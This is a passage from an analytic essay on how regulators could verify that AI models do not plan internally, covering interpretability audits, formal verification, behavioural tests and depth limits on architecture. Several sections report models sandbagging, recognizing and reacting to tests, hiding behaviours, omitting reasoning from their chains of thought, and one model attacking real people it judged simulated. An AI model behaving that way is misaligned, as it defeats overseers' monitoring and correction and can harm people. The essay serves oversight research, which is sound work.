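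Five clean results from the 80% test would be enough only if the tests failed independently of each other. But if one probe misses a plan because the network represents it in an unexpected way, a second probe of the same kind will probably miss it too.

Nobody can yet measure either error rate for frontier models, the most capable ones. To measure false alarms, a researcher would need frontier models known not to plan internally, but identifying them would require already being able to certify that a model doesn't plan. To measure detection, the researcher would need models known to plan. A few smaller models are known to, but these are the cases current methods were able to find, so a detection rate based on them would be too high.

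### Auditing exercises with planted behaviours

Researchers have partly avoided this problem by planting a known property in a model and asking others to find it. The planted properties have mostly been hidden habits or goals rather than search, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a test for planning would work.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to confess it. An automated investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best extra tool, which had the model continue many different pieces of raw text.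 On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22%. Tools that read or changed the model's activations did worse than the best prompting tools.

People have done better in at least one case, an earlier game described by Sheshadri and colleagues in which three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective. But neither that result nor the AuditBench figures can be used in the Bayes formula, which needs a false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate requires models with nothing planted in them, and all 56 AuditBench models had a planted behaviour.

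Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, did include harmless models in their test. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning that they hid their abilities during tests, and three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart by reading transcripts, varying prompts and probing activations. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three benign models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. When it was allowed to train the models, it got two right. Probes did better than reading transcripts, but the odd habits triggered them too. The researchers say that one investigating team and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates.

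False alarms have also occurred elsewhere. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor read models' answers about their own goals without knowing what to look for. When the prompt forbade a model to deny having goals, the auditor rarely concluded that an ordinary model had nothing to hide, although what it reported was mostly vague and harmless.

Larger exercises would give more precise figures, but these might not apply to real models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often with every method, but how easily interpretability tools could detect a quirk still varied greatly. Detection was often harder when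 the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted property would arise in practice. It was generally harder still in "student" models that had learned the quirk by copying another model's answers.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. All three tools had helped investigators find planted behaviours in earlier work, but none of them made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. This is a reason not to assume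 that a tool that performs well on planted behaviour will do as well on behaviour nobody planted, although the study excluded interventions such as patching, and predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from detecting search.

All these exercises also take for granted that the model behaves normally while people examine it, and some models can recognize tests.

### What mathematics rules out

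Rice's theorem (1953) is about the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. It shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether that function has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. People sometimes cite the theorem as proof that nobody could ever check a requirement like "no internal search or planning".

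The theorem does not settle the matter for a trained network, because it covers arbitrary programs, some of which run forever. A network with fixed weights does a limited amount of arithmetic per pass, on inputs of limited length, using numbers of limited precision. Its possible inputs are finite in number, and someone with unlimited time could run them all. The theorem also concerns what a program computes, while a ban on search concerns how the program computes it, which is where the lookup table and the breadth-first search on the grid differ.

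The practical obstacle is the amount of computation. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens each, so nobody can run them all. Verification software is designed to analyze many inputs at once. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) covers networks that use ReLUs, common components that pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Each ReLU can therefore be in one of two states, and a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90. The paper proves that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every case as networks grow.

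Exact verification that is hard in the worst case can still be feasible in practice. Katz and colleagues found that their software could ignore many of the ReLUs, and they proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs. One property was that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the same method for convolutional networks, which are often used on images. But language models have far more than 300 units, and the properties proved for the aircraft networks concern their outputs, not the algorithm that produces them.

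Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closer to using the algorithm. They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. By examining the weights, they worked out that the networks attend most strongly to the largest number and copy it. They then used this explanation to prove how accurate each network must be without running every input:

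| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the explanation is incomplete. A proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, and these worst cases add up across components. This only weakens the guarantee for a network this small, but it would probably make the guarantee worthless for a language model in which a fifth or more of the computation is unexplained.

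*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents grading explanations as another use for the method, since a more faithful explanation supports a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. A regulator could in principle use the method to compare two experts' accounts of the same small network.

AI models became much better at writing computer-checked proofs during 2026, which may make longer proofs about larger networks feasible, but any prover still needs a formal statement to prove. "The network reports no conflict when the other aircraft is beyond this distance" translates directly into inequalities. But to formalize "the network performs no search", somebody would first have to define, in terms of weights and activations, what counts as a candidate, a score and a selection, in a way that covers every form in which training might produce them. Gross and colleagues state the same condition for their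 method, which can cover any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification".

A developer could prove something narrower, for example that erasing a certain set of activations never changes the model's choice of timetable. That proof might be useful, but it would rule out only planning that relied on those activations.

### Accepting some error

A certificate can be useful without being perfect. Manufacturers label surgical instruments sterile without proving that every microbe on them is dead. The usual standard is at most a one-in-a-million chance that a microbe has survived on an instrument. Confirming this by testing finished instruments would require testing millions, so manufacturers instead put a known number of very hardy spores through the sterilizer, measure how quickly they die, and calculate how long the process must run. A law could similarly define "no internal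 search" as a small enough probability of search.

The manufacturer of a spore test knows how many spores went in, and chooses a kind that is harder to kill than the microbes likely to be on the instrument. Interpretability researchers would likewise need planted planners that are at least as hard to detect as natural ones, but the results from Szablewski and colleagues suggest that many planted behaviours are easier to detect. Researchers could probably make progress by training hundreds of small networks like the one that plays Sokoban, along with others too shallow to search, and giving them to inspectors who don't know which is which. This would measure the inspectors' error rates, though only for small networks.

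The tools are improving. To address the problem they found, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73% and 99.5% of the fifty most important features then recurred from one run to the next, compared with 4% to 39.5% before. The change reduced unexplained variation by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested. The Sokoban case is also encouraging, since the researchers found within a year what they had missed.

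Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prominent case for optimism about interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and he bet that within five to ten years it would work like an MRI scan, dependably diagnosing even very advanced models. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply by a researcher who once held a similar view, disputes that this is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Even if Anthropic meets its 2027 goal, finding no search in a model would not certify that there is none, because a tool that detects most problems still misses some.

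Despite this optimism, Amodei opposed making such tests compulsory at that stage, writing that "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". The essay favoured requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Anthropic would be subject to any such law, so Amodei is not a neutral judge. But the objection is good, and it applies more strongly to a ban on internal search, which would require companies to pass the test as well as run it.

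Amodei has since moved toward binding rules, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the risks had become clear enough to go beyond disclosure. The essay proposes compulsory testing by qualified third parties for models above a compute threshold. The tests would assess four risks, including loss of control, and the government could block a model that failed. The proposal leaves the testing method open. Under a rule like this, a tester who found internal planning could use it as evidence about loss of control. If they found none, they could report that, along with what they had examined and how, without certifying that the model does not plan.

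## Behavioural tests for planning

A regulator who can't get or interpret a model's weights can still give the model problems to solve and observe what it does. Behaviour alone cannot prove whether a network contains a search or a lookup table, because both can produce identical outputs. But some kinds of success are hard to achieve without planning, and the regulator could look for those.

### What an inspector could look for

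The most obvious sign of planning is success on problems that memorized rules should not solve. In the four-by-four grid, an inspector would move the walls and see whether the model still gets the piece out. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) applies the same idea to a network that learned chess from the engine Stockfish 17, testing it on positions unlike those in its training games.

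An inspector can also sort problems by how far ahead a player has to look. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) does this with puzzles in which one side can force checkmate in one to five moves. If a network solved nearly every mate in three and almost no mate in four, its behaviour would look like a fixed-depth search. A gradual decline in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because longer mates are also harder to recognize from the pattern of the pieces.

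Another sign is that the model performs better when it gets more computation per move, since a search can use the extra computation to examine more candidates. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a tournament rating of 2292 when its network picks moves alone and 2858 when a tree search runs 400 simulations before each move. The Sokoban network also solved more levels when researchers made it wait. But extra computation can also help a program that never looks ahead. For example, a program that guesses between two moves and is right 60% of the time will be right 68% of the time if it makes five independent guesses and takes the majority.

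Many networks also do a fixed amount of computation per pass, so an inspector cannot increase it to see whether performance improves. An inspector can give a language model more tokens to reason with, but much of the additional work then appears in its chain of thought, so an improvement is only weak evidence of search inside the activations.

Finally, an inspector can change the goal or the environment and see how quickly the model adjusts. Someone testing the hospital's scheduling model could tell it that theatre two closes at noon. If the model needs a thousand more examples to adjust, it is probably learning new habits. If it produces a good timetable at the first attempt, it may be planning, or it may be using a habit it learned from many earlier closures in training. Failure to adjust doesn't rule out search, because a network could search extensively for ways to reach one fixed goal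 but have no input for changing that goal.

### Grandmaster chess without explicit search

Chess is a demanding version of the first test, because most games soon reach a position that the network has never seen. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a strong player without giving it a search routine. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had the engine Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. Stockfish, which does search, took up to 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights and 16 layers to predict these 15.3 billion estimates.

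To play, a short program runs the network once for each legal move (usually about 30) and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Like the distance rule on the grid, the program never examines a sequence of moves.

In blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, the player earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, with credit given only for finding the entire winning sequence. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the score. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based estimates. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by researchers who work on Leela, also describes the result as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

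A behavioural test for planning would therefore flag a system whose engineers left search out. This might be a false alarm, but it might not be, because the network could have learned to search while calculating each score. Ruoss and colleagues themselves note that transformers may learn to spread iterative computation, which search requires, across their layers. They tested smaller networks that differed in depth but had the same number of weights:

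| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The jump at eight layers could mean that the network needs several layers to look ahead, or just that deeper networks are better at judging positions. Neither explanation accounts for why four layers did worse than two. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside a chess network, but it was one of Leela's, which learn from games played with the help of a tree search. To settle whether the network trained on Stockfish's estimates also looks ahead, somebody would have to run similar interventions on it.

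The player's mistakes are just as hard to interpret. In winning positions it sometimes switched between ways to win, and occasionally failed to win at all. This doesn't prove that it can't plan, because the training data scored every forced checkmate at 100%, so the network had no reason to prefer a mate in three to a mate in five. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish pick the move whenever the five best options all had predicted chances of winning above 99% and Stockfish agreed that the position was that good. In games that reached such positions, the tested system therefore included some outside search.

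The rating also depended on the opponents. Against other programs it was only 2299, perhaps because people resign lost games while programs play on, or because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. A law that capped performance would have to specify the opponents as well as the game.

### What success reveals about a model's knowledge

Performance is better evidence of what a model has learned about its environment than of the algorithm it uses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that those predictions can be recovered from its choices.

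People use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a model that approximates the probability of each possible next state of the environment, given the current state and an action.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same over time. The agent receives a goal as an input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "go to the store room, then the lift, then ward three", or a choice between such sequences.

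The agent also has to be competent. For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent works or how anyone trained it. If P̂ is the probability recovered from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a hospital trolley slips on a wet corridor 25% of the time, and the agent driving it has a δ of 0.1, meaning it succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals of up to 11 steps, the recovered estimate of the slip rate is within about 20 percentage points of the truth. The margin of error falls to about 6 points for goals of up to 101 steps, and to about 2 points for 1,001 steps. An agent with a δ of 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best one. If it can do that well on goals of up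 to 1,001 steps, it must still encode the slip rate to within about 6 points.

The proof relies on which half of an either-or goal the agent pursues. For example, an inspector could tell the trolley's agent to go left and then slip at most 20 times in 100 attempts, or else go right and then slip more than 20 times. A competent agent must pursue the likelier option, so its first turn shows which option is likelier. If the inspector repeats this with 21, 22 and so on, the number at which the agent switches sides gives an estimate of the slip rate. The proof requires competence only on a small set of goals like these.

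The theorem does not apply to myopic agents, which pursue only goals that their next action must achieve. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond fully visible environments and deterministic agents, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

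A policy can contain a world model without planning. The theorem applies to every sufficiently competent policy, including an enormous lookup table that stores a good action for every history and goal. An inspector could recover accurate slip rates from the table by the same method, even though the table never predicts anything or compares plans while it runs. Its entries reflect the slip rates because whoever or whatever filled them in had to take slipping into account. A real network would be too small to hold such a table, but it could still rely on a learned shortcut, as the chess network may do.

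If a scheduling model handles long and varied goals nearly as well as possible, a regulator could use the theorem to reject a developer's claim that the model has learned only superficial habits and nothing about how operating theatres behave. Such knowledge is one of the things a planner needs, so the regulator could then require a closer inspection. It could not treat the result as proof of internal search.

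The formula would be difficult to apply to a real hospital, though, because δ depends on how well the best possible agent would do there, which nobody knows. The theorem's bound is also loose for rare events. For an agent with 101 steps and a δ of 0.1, the estimated probability of a one-in-a-thousand event can be off by nearly five in a thousand. The agent could therefore perform very well without having learned that the power sometimes fails.

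### How much models can work out without writing

Any planning a language model does before it writes anything leaves no trace in the text, so an inspector would want to know how much reasoning it can do at that stage. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for this before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) concludes that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

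The institute measured unwritten reasoning with mathematics problems, which it graded by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best model the institute had tested before managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

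Solving a 40-minute problem without a chain of thought doesn't require planning, because a model may recognize a trick that a student would have to look for. But the result weakens the argument that any elaborate plan would have to appear in the chain of thought because the model couldn't hold it in its activations. That argument would otherwise reassure a regulator. It had some force for long plans when models could solve only 6-minute problems this way, but it has much less now that they can solve 40-minute ones.

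OpenAI studied where this ability comes from in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It measured how easy a model is to monitor indirectly, by how capable the model is without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. Models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, were more capable without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also improved this capability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor as developers scale them up.

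draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and wants every leading developer to publish its own figures. If the link holds, developers will increase unwritten reasoning just by making models better at predicting text, which they do anyway. A limit on silent planning that a regulator established for one model would then be out of date for the next.

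The chain of thought is also less informative when models can choose what to leave out of it. According to 凤凰网, recent models are better than earlier ones at omitting something from their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models omit things in ordinary use.

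### Why failure is weak evidence

A model may show no sign of planning because the test was bad. Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do, and small choices in how they do it can matter. When Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old OpenAI language model, they gave it the whole game in standard chess notation because this reduces hallucinations. It then solved 66.5% of the puzzles. An inspector who described the board in some other way might have got a much lower score and concluded that the model couldn't look ahead at all.

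The test may also leave out the situations in which the model plans. The hospital's model might use a learned routine to schedule eleven operations in three theatres, and compare timetables only when there are forty operations and two anaesthetists have called in sick. An inspector who has never seen such a day may not think to include it in the test.

The model may also recognize the test. In one pre-release test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be under evaluation. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

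A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's automated audits come closer to measuring whether it acts, because they use interpretability tools to look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% come from different tests, so the gap between them means little. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic barely estimates how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without such estimates, a regulator can't correct a test result for the model's suspicions.

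A model might also do badly on purpose. The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarizes an earlier AISI report, which found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but found no evidence that they did so spontaneously. That summary dates from the start of the year, and models in December are more capable. It would be unwise to assume that every model performs as well as it can, particularly in a test where doing well would make it illegal.

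A positive result is more reliable than a negative one. In July 2026 another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Similarly, a model that plans skilfully has shown that it can plan, even if it believes it is being tested.

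### What 300 clean trials would show

Suppose that an inspector accepts these problems and just wants to put a number on a clean result. The model plans in some unknown share p of tasks of a certain kind. The inspector draws 300 of these tasks at random, and would notice planning whenever it happened. The chance of noticing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

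(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994.

The inspector can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model plans in less than about 1% of such tasks. A common shortcut for estimating this limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials.

One percent can still be a lot. A model that handles a million requests a day could plan in nearly 10,000 of them and be consistent with the result. The calculation also fails in several ways if the assumptions are wrong:

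- If the inspector notices planning only 40% of the time when it happens, the limit rises from 1% to about 2.5%.
- If the 300 tasks are really ten puzzles with the names changed, the inspector may have only ten independent trials. The limit is then about 26%.
- If the model plans only when it doesn't suspect a test, only the unsuspecting runs count. With suspicion in 96% of runs, 300 trials would include about 12 of those, and the limit for them would be about 22%.

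More importantly, the limit applies only to the set of tasks the inspector sampled from. Three hundred clean trials on routine timetables give no upper limit for emergencies. A contract could address this by naming the set of tasks and promising a maximum rate within it. A statute that said "no planning" without naming any tasks would leave the inspector with no defined set to sample from.

### Auditing a statistic, as with price collusion

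Competition authorities have a related problem with pricing software. If two shops let learning algorithms set their prices, the algorithms may settle on prices above the competitive level, even though nobody agreed to collude or programmed them to do so. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes that regulators test a statistical property of the seller's data instead of looking for a hidden strategy. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) improve the test in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*.

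The property is regret, the extra profit a seller would have made by charging different prices while its rivals' prices stayed the same. When two sellers keep prices artificially high, each could usually earn more by undercutting the other. A seller that keeps passing up this profit has high regret, unlike one that competes normally.

There is more than one way to calculate regret. Suppose a seller charges £10 on half its days and £8 on the other half. Charging £9 instead would have earned it £20 more on each £10 day but £20 less on each £8 day, so charging £9 every day would have gained nothing. If no other single price does better, the seller has no regret compared with the best fixed price. Calibrated regret makes the comparison separately for each price the seller used. Switching to £9 only on the £10 days would have gained £20 on half the days, so the calibrated regret is at least £10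 a day. Hartline and colleagues prefer this stricter measure because an opponent can manipulate algorithms that satisfy only the weaker one into charging too much.

A seller will very probably pass the test if its true calibrated regret is below the threshold and its data are good enough, and will very probably fail if its estimated regret is at least twice the threshold. A seller can also fail because its records contain too little data to show that it behaved well. When there are gaps in the data, the refined test uses the highest calibrated regret compatible with the available data. The 2024 paper requires that a good algorithm be able to record enough data with only a small loss of profit and some extra time.

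Hartline and colleagues suggest that their approach amounts to a per se rule, which in competition law makes certain conduct illegal without proof that it caused harm in the particular case. The regulator doesn't need to know whether the algorithm "intended" to collude, or how it worked.

An absence requirement could try the same approach, replacing "does not plan" with a statistic that an auditor can calculate from a model's records. This could be a goal-directedness score like the one from MacDermott and colleagues, or a measure of how quickly the model's results recover after a change of goal. Either could have a published threshold, a required number of trials and a known error rate, which would make it far easier to enforce than a clause about activations.

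But these statistics rise when the model does its job well. A seller with low regret sets prices that suit the market, as an honest seller wants to do anyway, so the collusion audit requires little that good sellers would not choose. The hospital, by contrast, wants to buy a model that recovers quickly when a theatre closes. A maximum on that statistic would penalize competence, and the chess player would exceed it whether or not it searches internally.

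A behavioural limit on planning would also be easier to evade than the collusion audit. The audit uses records of real sales, so a seller can lower its regret only by changing its prices or giving up profits elsewhere. A developer could meet the planning limit by making its model perform worse on the audited tasks, unless the auditor used records from the model's ordinary work.

The method would fit better if the statistic measured the harm that people fear from planning. The hospital could audit a random sample of real cases to see how often its scheduling agent carries on with a task after staff have told it to stop, and apply the formula for clean trials. A model that compared a thousand timetables internally would pass if it reliably stopped when told. This would be a rule on behaviour, and it would have to replace the hospital's clause against internal search.

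## Limits on architecture

A hospital that can't tell whether its scheduling model searches internally could instead limit how much the model can work out before it must write something readable. The model could still plan, but the limit would push long plans into the chain of thought, where staff or monitoring software can look at them. An engineer could check the limit from the model's design, without decoding any weights.

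### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Limits on architecture rely on how information moves through a transformer. In a transformer with 60 layers, information travels only upward during a pass, from layer 1 to layer 60. Later passes can reuse stored activations, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced, so even a comparison that spans many tokens gets at most 60 layers of consecutive processing. Only the token that the model has just written travels from the top back to the bottom. To reason for longer, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from it.

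*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) used this to argue that models have to think out loud on hard enough tasks. It asked developers to consider how design decisions affect people's ability to monitor the text. The argument covers only architectures with this bottleneck, which a developer can remove by letting activations flow from the top layer back to the bottom.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

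Counting layers is a simple but unreliable way to measure unwritten reasoning, because engineers disagree about what a layer is and some kinds of layer do more consecutive work than others. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) borrow a measure from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They describe a network as a circuit, a diagram of simple operations called gates, each of which combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or transforms a single number. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to an output.

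A circuit can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 999 additions, but the circuit's depth is only ten. Depth is the number of rounds that must happen one after another, however many additions each round contains.

Many circuits compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of Length(P) ].

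The minimum covers only circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of weights. Without this condition, a very large lookup table could make a long computation look shallow.

A model's opaque serial depth is the largest depth of computation between points that someone has marked as readable, normally the tokens. The count restarts at each readable token, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has only the opaque serial depth of its deepest single pass.

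Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a large network. But any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network is nearly a circuit. The algorithm starts at each readable point and works backwards through the network's operations until it reaches other readable points. It adds up the depth along every route and keeps the largest total. A sum of n numbers counts as ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds.

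Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and applies a ReLU (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), for a depth of 3.

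The total is 9. The same method, applied by hand to Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths, gives much larger numbers:

| Gemma 3 model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 1B | 4,490 |
| 4B | 6,206 |
| 12B | 8,754 |
| 27B | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Input length affects depth even less, since doubling it adds only 20 for the largest model.

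The team also published software that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. It needs only the architecture, so a developer can run it before training the model. It misses some simplifications, so its figures for Gemma are about 28% too high.

### Why planning should need depth

There is a theoretical reason to expect a depth limit to restrict planning in particular. It concerns Markov decision processes, planning problems where each action has several possible results with known probabilities. Suppose operations at a hospital overrun at random, and the hospital can reassign its operating theatres every hour. The best decision at nine o'clock depends on how good each possible situation at ten would be, which depends on the best decisions at ten, and so on. The standard method works backwards from the end of the day, and it can't find the best decisions for one hour until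 it has found them for the next.

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan in a Markov decision process is as hard to speed up by parallel computation as any problem solvable in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that shallow circuits, whose depth grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the problem's size, cannot solve every such problem. If they are right, shallow circuits cannot solve Markov decision processes in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

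That inference is reasonable, but a regulator can't derive a numerical limit from it. The theory describes how the required depth grows with problem size for exact solutions to the hardest cases. A depth of 5,000 is probably enough to schedule eleven operations fairly well, but the theory can't confirm this.

The 1987 paper also shows that the problems become easy to solve in parallel when each action has only one possible result, as in finding a path through the four-by-four grid. A circuit can work out every two-move route at once, then join those into four-move routes, then eight-move routes, so each extra round doubles the length of the routes it can find. This is why the transformers in the theoretical work on graph search could search so far ahead with so few layers. A depth limit would therefore restrict planning under uncertainty much more than finding a route.

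### Rules for what counts as readable

The depth figure depends heavily on which points someone marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can use the information at a point to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training pushed that point toward human-like text. They concede that neither check gives a clean formal definition.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, turned the idea about training into a set of rules in September 2026. Roughly, a step counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

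- Training started the model off producing human-understandable material at that step, such as text, code or images.
- The model uses only symbols that got their meaning from that training, so a developer can't add a private vocabulary.
- The developer hasn't modified the model to treat the symbols as a code for something else, such as its own activations.
- Training doesn't send gradients back through the step. Redwood thinks the other conditions already imply this, but states it separately because it matters so much.

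A chain of thought can meet all four conditions and still be gibberish. Reinforcement learning sometimes garbles a model's reasoning text, and Redwood Research deliberately counts the garbled text as readable. Nobody can predict before training how legible the text will be, and a rule requiring clean English would encourage developers to train the text to look nice, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

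For a standard transformer with full attention, Redwood Research gives this approximation, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context⌉ + 17).

Width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and context is the maximum number of tokens the network can take in. If a model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of its width and context are 13 and 17. Each layer then adds 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 to the model's depth, for a total of about 60 × 86 = 5,160.

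Other designs can raise this figure a little or enormously. A looped transformer runs some or all of its layers several times before it writes a token. If the example model ran all its layers four times, its depth would quadruple. Latent reasoning designs go further. Meta's COCONUT feeds the final activations of one pass back into the first layer instead of a written token, so each reasoning step adds another full pass to the opaque path.

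| Version of the example model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Standard | 5,160 |
| Twice the width | 5,400 |
| All layers looped four times | 20,640 |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,160,000 |

Some designs that look like latent reasoning score much lower. Mamba models have only moderately more depth than transformers. They pass an opaque state from token to token, which would normally make depth grow with the length of the text, but a shallower parallel computation gives the same results. Text diffusion models, which write a whole draft at once and then revise it, also score low if only tokens pass from one draft to the next. Google's DiffusionGemma passes activations too, and it scores high.

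### A depth cap in place of a ban on search

Suppose the hospital replaces "The model performs no internal search or planning" with "The model's opaque serial depth, calculated by Redwood's method, does not exceed 10,000." The example model, which has 60 layers, complies with a depth of 5,160. A model of the same width that runs 15 layers four times has the same depth, because the calculation doesn't depend on whether layers are separate or reused. If the developer of the example model runs all 60 layers twice, the depth is 10,320 and the developer is in breach.

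This clause is far easier to enforce than the original. The developer can work out the answer before training, and two competent engineers who follow the same method should get similar answers. Because the calculation gives an upper bound, a result below 10,000 shows that the model complies. A result above 10,000 might only mean that nobody has found the shallowest circuit yet, but the developer knows the architecture best and can look for a shallower one. An inspector who probes for planning and finds none can't be nearly as sure that the model complies with the original clause.

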